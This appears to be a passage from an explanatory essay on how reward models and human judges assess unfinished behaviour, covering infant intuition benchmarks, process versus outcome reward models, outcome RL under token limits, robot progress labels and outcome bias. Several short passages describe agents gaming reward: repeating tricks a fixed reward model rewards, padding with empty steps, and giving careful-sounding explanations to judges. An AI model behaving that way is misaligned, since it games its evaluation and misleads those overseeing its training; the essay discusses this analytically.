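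People seem to fill in what is missing from unfinished behaviour. Drawing on psychological research into mental simulation and counterfactual thinking, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that people judge partial reasoning by imagining how it will continue and comparing it with what the reasoner could have done instead. Their argument agrees with the evidence that people judge clips by regret. Whether a reward model also takes likely continuations into account depends on how engineers train it.

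The last difference is that engineers train agents to raise a reward model's score. A head waiter who mistakes a show of effort for a real attempt misjudges one trip, but if a reward model makes the same mistake, training will tend to produce more of the behaviour that triggers it. The agent that waited on a ladder instead of fetching a key may be an example. Agents can also exploit people's judgments, as when a waiter pretends to be busy. But the head waiter can become suspicious, whereas a fixed reward model will keep rewarding the same trick until someone retrains it.

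### Infants and neural networks watch the same films

The *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) lets researchers compare infants' expectations about agents with those of machines. It consists of silent animations, seen from above, of simple shapes moving around a grid. In one task, an observer watches eight films in which an agent always goes to the same one of two objects. The objects then swap places. In the expected test film, the agent goes to its usual object in that object's new place. In the unexpected film, it returns to the usual place and reaches the other object. An observer who thinks the agent wants its usual object should be more surprised by the unexpected film, although it looks more like the earlier ones.

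*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) tested 58 infants aged 11 months over video calls. The analysis covered 288 sessions on six tasks and measured surprise by looking time.

| Task | Film that should surprise | Did infants look longer at it? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | The agent goes to a new object | Yes ($p = 0.049$) |
| Multi-agent | The familiar agent, rather than a new one, goes to a new object | No ($p = 0.071$, in the opposite direction) |
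| Inaccessible goal | The agent changes objects although it can still reach its usual one | No ($p = 0.891$) |
| Efficient agent | An agent that took direct routes now takes a needless detour | Yes ($p = 0.008$) |
| Inefficient agent | An agent that always took detours takes another | No ($p = 0.119$) |
| Instrumental action | The agent fetches a key it doesn't need | No ($p = 0.853$) |

The result on the goal-directed task was barely statistically significant, but an earlier experiment with 26 infants had found the same effect on both tasks where infants succeeded. Infants' failures on the other tasks don't show that they lack the expectations those tasks tested. For example, the new agent in the multi-agent task appeared only in the expected film, so infants may have looked longer at that film because the agent was new.

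Stojnić and colleagues then tested three neural networks on the films, after training them on thousands of simpler ones. Two networks predicted the agent's next movement and the third predicted the next frame. The researchers measured each network's surprise as its largest prediction error in a film. On the goal-directed task, one network predicted that the agent would return to the same place, and the other two made no clear prediction. Over all six tasks, the networks' surprise differed from the infants' by 0.30 to 0.49 on a standardised scale. A hypothetical observer that was never surprised differed from the infants by only 0.14.

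That last comparison may make the networks look worse than they are. Infants reacted reliably on only two tasks, so any observer that reacts strongly on other tasks will seem unlike them, even if its reactions are sensible. The researchers also conclude that infants, unlike the networks, expect even a previously inefficient agent to act efficiently in a new setting. The evidence for this is thin, because infants did not look significantly longer when such an agent took another detour. The researchers rely on the lack of a significant difference between this task and the efficient-agent task, but a small study could easily miss such a difference.

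These networks predicted behaviour and did not learn rewards, so the comparison doesn't test a reward model directly. Stojnić and colleagues left out inverse reinforcement learning because it requires acting in the environment, and the benchmark provides only films.

Later systems have done better. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) used a form of inverse planning that learns each agent's preferences and efficiency from the eight earlier films. Suppose an observer starts as though she had already seen the agent choose each of two objects once. After seeing it choose the blue object eight more times, she gives a probability of 9/10 that it will choose blue next. If the agent then heads for the red object, she has to greatly revise her estimate of its current goal, and the program counts a large revision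 of this kind as surprise. It also measures changes in the agent's apparent efficiency and how poorly its overall model explains the observed behaviour.

*Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) presents IRENE, a neural network that represents each scene as a graph of objects and their positions. This version of the benchmark groups the films into five tasks. The table shows how often each system rated the unexpected film as more surprising than its expected counterpart. Guessing would score 50%.

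| Task | Three original networks | Video transformer | IRENE | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred object | 26.3–48.3% | 80.8% | 48.5% | 99.7% |
| Multi-agent | 48.2–50.3% | 49.2% | 74.9% | 99.2% |
| Inaccessible goal | 74.0–81.6% | 85.5% | 85.8% | 99.7% |
| Efficient action | 82.5–88.8% | 77.1% | 94.7% | 96.0% |
| Instrumental action | 67.0–79.9% | 84.7% | 71.5% | 98.5% |

Hein and Diepold's 2022 video transformer apparently learned that agents prefer particular objects, but not which agent preferred which object. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* reports that the transformer matched infants more closely than earlier networks did, but tended to exploit peculiarities of its training data. IRENE was better at linking preferences to agents, but did no better than guessing on the preferred-object task.

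The Bayesian model's designers gave it substantial help in reaching its near-perfect scores. They built in the assumptions that agents have goals, plan routes to them and give up on objects they can't reach, supplied the exact positions of everything in the scene, and tuned the model's measure of surprise on similar artificial films. Bortoletto and colleagues left it out of their own comparison because of its strong assumptions and tailored measure. Its scores show that these assumptions are nearly enough to solve the tasks, but not how a system could learn them. A score of 99% also doesn't match the behaviour of infants, who reacted reliably on only two of the six tasks. Every film stops when the agent reaches an object, so a system could score perfectly on this benchmark without being able to recognise a failed attempt.

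### Correct so far, or likely to succeed?

Engineers can see more clearly how reward models treat unfinished work when that work is written reasoning. A language model often solves a problem in steps before giving an answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which score the whole response, from process reward models, which score each step. A process score can mean that the reasoning is correct so far, or that it will probably lead to a correct answer.

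Suppose four guests share a bill of 120 plus a 10% service charge, and a language model is working out what each owes. It correctly calculates the service charge as 12, but then gives the total as 122. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines reasoning as wrong from its first error onwards, because later steps inherit the error. By this definition, the solution is wrong from "122" onwards. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) instead defines the score as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the steps so far. If the model corrects such errors half the time, the score after "122" should be 0.5.

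The two scores can also differ in the other direction. The model might start listing every combination of coins that makes 132, with each line correct, but never reach an answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses "process reward model" for a model that scores whether the work is correct so far, but acknowledges that researchers also use the name for models that predict eventual success.

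What a score for an unfinished solution should measure depends on its use. Someone checking a proof needs to find the first error. A program choosing which unfinished solution to continue needs each one's chance of success, which *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) identifies as the best score for that purpose. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the chance of success is the value of a state, so adding it up as a reward for each step would be dangerous. An agent whose chance is 0.8 could write ten empty steps and collect 8, which repeats the error of treating means as ends. Rewarding only the change in the score avoids this, because an empty step then earns nothing.

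Engineers often estimate a partial solution's chance of success by having a language model finish it several times. If six of eight attempts reach the correct answer, the estimate is 0.75. With so few attempts, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.15. It also depends on which model finishes the solution, since a strong model can recover from an error that a weak one can't. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that training on such estimates gave worse results than training on labels from human annotators or from a language model acting as judge. One reason may be that a model can reach the correct answer despite a flawed step, which then gets a good label.

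It is also risky for a program to discard a partial solution based on such estimates. Doing so is safe only if no correct continuation exists, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* points out that learned reward models generally can't guarantee this.

### Standard reward models on half an answer

Most reward models for language learn only from comparisons of complete responses, and the training uses only the score at the last token (a word or part of a word), so nothing in the training makes the earlier scores meaningful. Nikulkov tested how well reward models given only the first half of each of two responses could pick the full response that people or labelling models preferred. He compared standard models with ones trained by his own method to predict their final score from every point in the response.

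| Starting model | Standard: whole response | Standard: first half | New method: whole response | New method: first half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% | 84.2% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 52.3% | 86.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 50.4% | 89.7% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% | 90.4% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 60.1% | 93.6% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 93.6% | 88.9% |
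| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 92.5% | 84.7% |

The standard models did little better than guessing on half a response. The halves evidently contained useful information, because the new method used it without losing much accuracy on whole responses. The method adds a penalty for the squared difference between each intermediate score and the final one. If half the responses with the same beginning end with a score of 2 and half with 6, an intermediate score of 4, the average, gives the smallest penalty. A second penalty discourages sudden jumps between neighbouring tokens.

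Nikulkov notes that the score for an unfinished response reflects the expected final result rather than the quality of the text so far. It also depends on which model writes the rest, just as a judge's view of a driving clip depends on how she expects the car to behave next. In one example, a response lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but writes 10 instead of 8. The score falls sharply at the error and partly recovers as the later numbers turn out right. If the score measured only whether the response was correct so far, it would have stayed down.

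The method is still a weak detector of errors. On a test of finding the first mistake in mathematical reasoning, a version trained on mathematics averaged 44.9 out of 100, while a process model trained with step-by-step labels averaged 78.3. The second model was also about nine times as large, so the labels don't account for the whole gap. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) describes two case studies in which an outcome model's scores fluctuated erratically and had little relation to which steps were correct.

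Other evidence is more favourable to standard models. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) compared the scores of partial and complete responses to 50 prompts. The correlation rose from 0.51 after the first block of tokens to 0.97 after the third. This may not conflict with Nikulkov's results, because some prompts may get high scores whatever the response. That would produce a correlation even if partial scores didn't help to choose between two responses to the same prompt. By the third block, the model may also have seen most of the response.

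### What happens when unfinished work scores zero

Many developers now train reasoning models within a token limit and reward only a correct final answer. A solution cut off by the limit scores zero, however good it was. But a teacher who collected an exam paper halfway through a correct proof would not conclude that the student couldn't finish it.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared twenty models trained with outcome RL with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics problems. It split each change in score into three parts, which were finishing within the token limit, answering correctly more often when they finished, and solving problems that the original model got wrong in all eight attempts. With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change.

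On problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the original models scored 0.44 and the trained models 0.68. When Yang gave the original models 64,000 tokens, they scored 0.80, so they could already solve many of these problems. It would have been a mistake to read their low score at 4,000 tokens as inability when they had run out of room.

Besides saving tokens, training improved accuracy on physics problems. In sixteen cases, the original model already finished at least 93% of its physics solutions within the limit used in training, yet all sixteen trained models were right more often when they finished. Few solved problems that the original model could not solve at all. Models adapted to whatever length earned the most reward, so when the limit was generous, they learned to write more, and some then finished less often.

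Rewarding only the answer also gives full credit to a lucky guess. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), 66 of 996 correct answers had low scores for their reasoning. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* likewise found errors in a substantial share of the correct solutions that its annotators checked. By contrast, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found such cases extremely rare in mathematics, which it attributes to the many possible wrong answers. The studies used different problems and definitions of bad reasoning, so no single rate applies. The explanation suggests that guessing will matter most when a model only has to say which of two responses is better, since a random guess is then right half the time.

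### Robots that nearly finish

A robot's reward model often has to estimate from a video how much of an instructed task, such as "put the cup on the shelf", the robot has done. A simple way to train the model is to use videos of successful attempts and label each frame with the fraction of the video that has passed, so that the middle frame gets 0.5 and the last gets 1. The model then learns that progress increases with time. This labelling assumes that every video ends at the goal. If one stops early, as the video of the waiter at cell 3 did, its last frame still gets a 1, although the task is unfinished.

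In 2025 Jiahui Zhang and colleagues addressed the shortage of failed attempts with ReWiND, a method that plays part of a successful video backwards. The robot seems to undo its work, and the labels are lowered to match, so progress no longer always increases with time. However, a cup moving smoothly back to where it started doesn't look much like one slipping out of a gripper.

In 2026 Tony Lee and colleagues used two other methods in RoboReward, a collection of robot videos for training and testing reward models. They cut videos of successes short to create examples of partial progress, and they paired videos with the wrong instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a cup on the shelf shows a failure if the instruction was to put the cup in the sink. An observer without the instruction would have to infer whether the robot had failed or had succeeded at a different task. None of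 the existing models they tested did well across all tasks.

A label of partial progress doesn't show why the film ends before the cup is on the shelf. The label may be good enough for training, because the task is unfinished whatever the reason, but an assistant deciding whether to help would need to know the reason.

### People are not a clean standard

People's judgments of intention depend partly on whether they approve of the result, so engineers can't simply aim to copy them. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who is told that a new programme will increase profits and also affect the environment. In both versions of the story, the chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants profit, and the predicted effect follows. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said that he harmed it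 intentionally. When it helped the environment, only 23% said that he helped it intentionally.

The chairman has the same aim and the same foresight in both stories. By Duff's test he intends neither side effect, since his plan would not fail without either one. Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, replicated Knobe's result in 2018 with thousands of participants. Some researchers think people call the harm intentional because they want to blame the chairman, while Knobe argued that moral considerations are part of how people understand intentional action. Knobe's question was about acting intentionally, which isn't the same as having an intention, so the result doesn't show that people think the chairman was aiming at the harm.

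Outcomes also affect how people judge decisions. In five experiments, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) described choices with uncertain results to students. In one case, a doctor decides to operate on a man's heart, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Students rated the doctor's thinking as better when the patient survived than when he died, although they had all the relevant information the doctor had. The students they asked said that outcomes should not count. Sriraj Aiyer and colleagues replicated the first experiment in 2023 and found the same bias.

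How much outcomes affect people's moral judgments depends on what they are asked to judge. In 2008 the psychologist Fiery Cushman varied what people in short stories wanted, what they believed and what harm they caused. Judgments of whether an act was wrong depended mainly on the person's beliefs and wishes, while judgments of blame and punishment also depended on whether the person had caused harm. If someone tried to poison a rival and failed, for example, people assigned less blame and punishment when the rival then died from an unrelated cause than when the rival lived. The failed attempt is the same in both cases, so blame ratings can be a poor guide to what someone was trying to do.

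Engineers who ask people to rate an agent's behaviour may get different data depending on whether they ask what the agent was trying to do, whether it acted wrongly, or what should happen to it. Engineers usually ask only which of two clips people prefer, so people decide for themselves which of these questions to answer.

A reward model that learns from a language model's labels instead of people's could still pick up a human bias, and in a stronger form. In 2024 Guilherme Almeida and colleagues repeated eight studies of moral and legal judgment with four language models, including GPT-4. How closely the models matched people varied from study to study, but they tended to exaggerate the effects found in people, partly because their answers varied less. Those models are now old, and current ones may answer differently.

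### Should a reward model copy people's attributions?

The best reason for reward models to copy people's judgments is that people can separate what an agent was trying to do from what happened to it. Someone who asks a robot for soup usually wants it to learn from a spill it could have avoided, but not to avoid a good route because a child once ran into the robot there. Many tasks also have no reliable test of success. Kim and colleagues give customer service and education as examples, where human judgment may be the best evidence available.

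One argument against copying people is that training could turn their biases into goals. Suppose a robot can carry soup through the bar or along the corridor. The reward for the bar route is 10 if nothing spills, which happens 80% of the time, and −20 otherwise, for an average of 4. The reward for the corridor is always 6. Someone who judges the choice by its average reward will always prefer the corridor, but someone who compares the results of one trip by each route will prefer the bar 80% of the time. Collecting more of these single-trip comparisons will only increase the program's confidence in the wrong route.

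Kim and colleagues argue that people already judge this second way, and often prefer a sound decision to one that happened to turn out better. Baron and Hershey's results suggest that people think they should judge this way but don't fully manage it. It would therefore be safer to ask judges about the decision before they see the result, or to hide the result altogether.

Part of the problem in this example is that the program records preferences instead of amounts. If it recorded the amounts, it would find averages of 4 and 6 and choose the corridor. When a program can repeat a decision many times and measure the results accurately, scoring results rewards good decisions in the long run. Scoring decisions helps more when there are few trials, when some disasters are too rare to appear in the data, or when judges report only which trip went better.

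Results can also tell a judge something she didn't know. Suppose half of all waiters are careful and spill soup on 5% of their trips, while the rest are careless and spill it on 50%. After seeing one spill, she should be 91% confident that the waiter is careless. This is sound inference rather than outcome bias. Baron and Hershey could call their students biased only because the students knew everything relevant that the doctor had known. Judges of real agents seldom know that much, so hiding results from them also hides evidence.

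Scoring an agent's decisions rather than its results has a further weakness when the agent is trained on those scores. A judge has to rely on what the agent seems to have known and considered, and an agent that explains itself can learn to give explanations that sound careful. A spilled bowl or a wrong answer is harder to explain away. Where a reliable check of the result exists, it is worth keeping even if judges also score the reasoning.

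One way to combine these is to estimate the user's goal and the quality of the agent's decisions separately. A program could first infer what the user wants, allowing for slips, mistaken beliefs and interruptions as people do. It could then score the agent's decisions by how well they served that goal, given what the agent could have known, and use measured results to correct both estimates. This would let engineers penalise harmful side effects without copying people's tendency to call them intentional. But the score depends on the inferred goal, so a program that misreads what the user wants will reward careful decisions in pursuit of the wrong thing.
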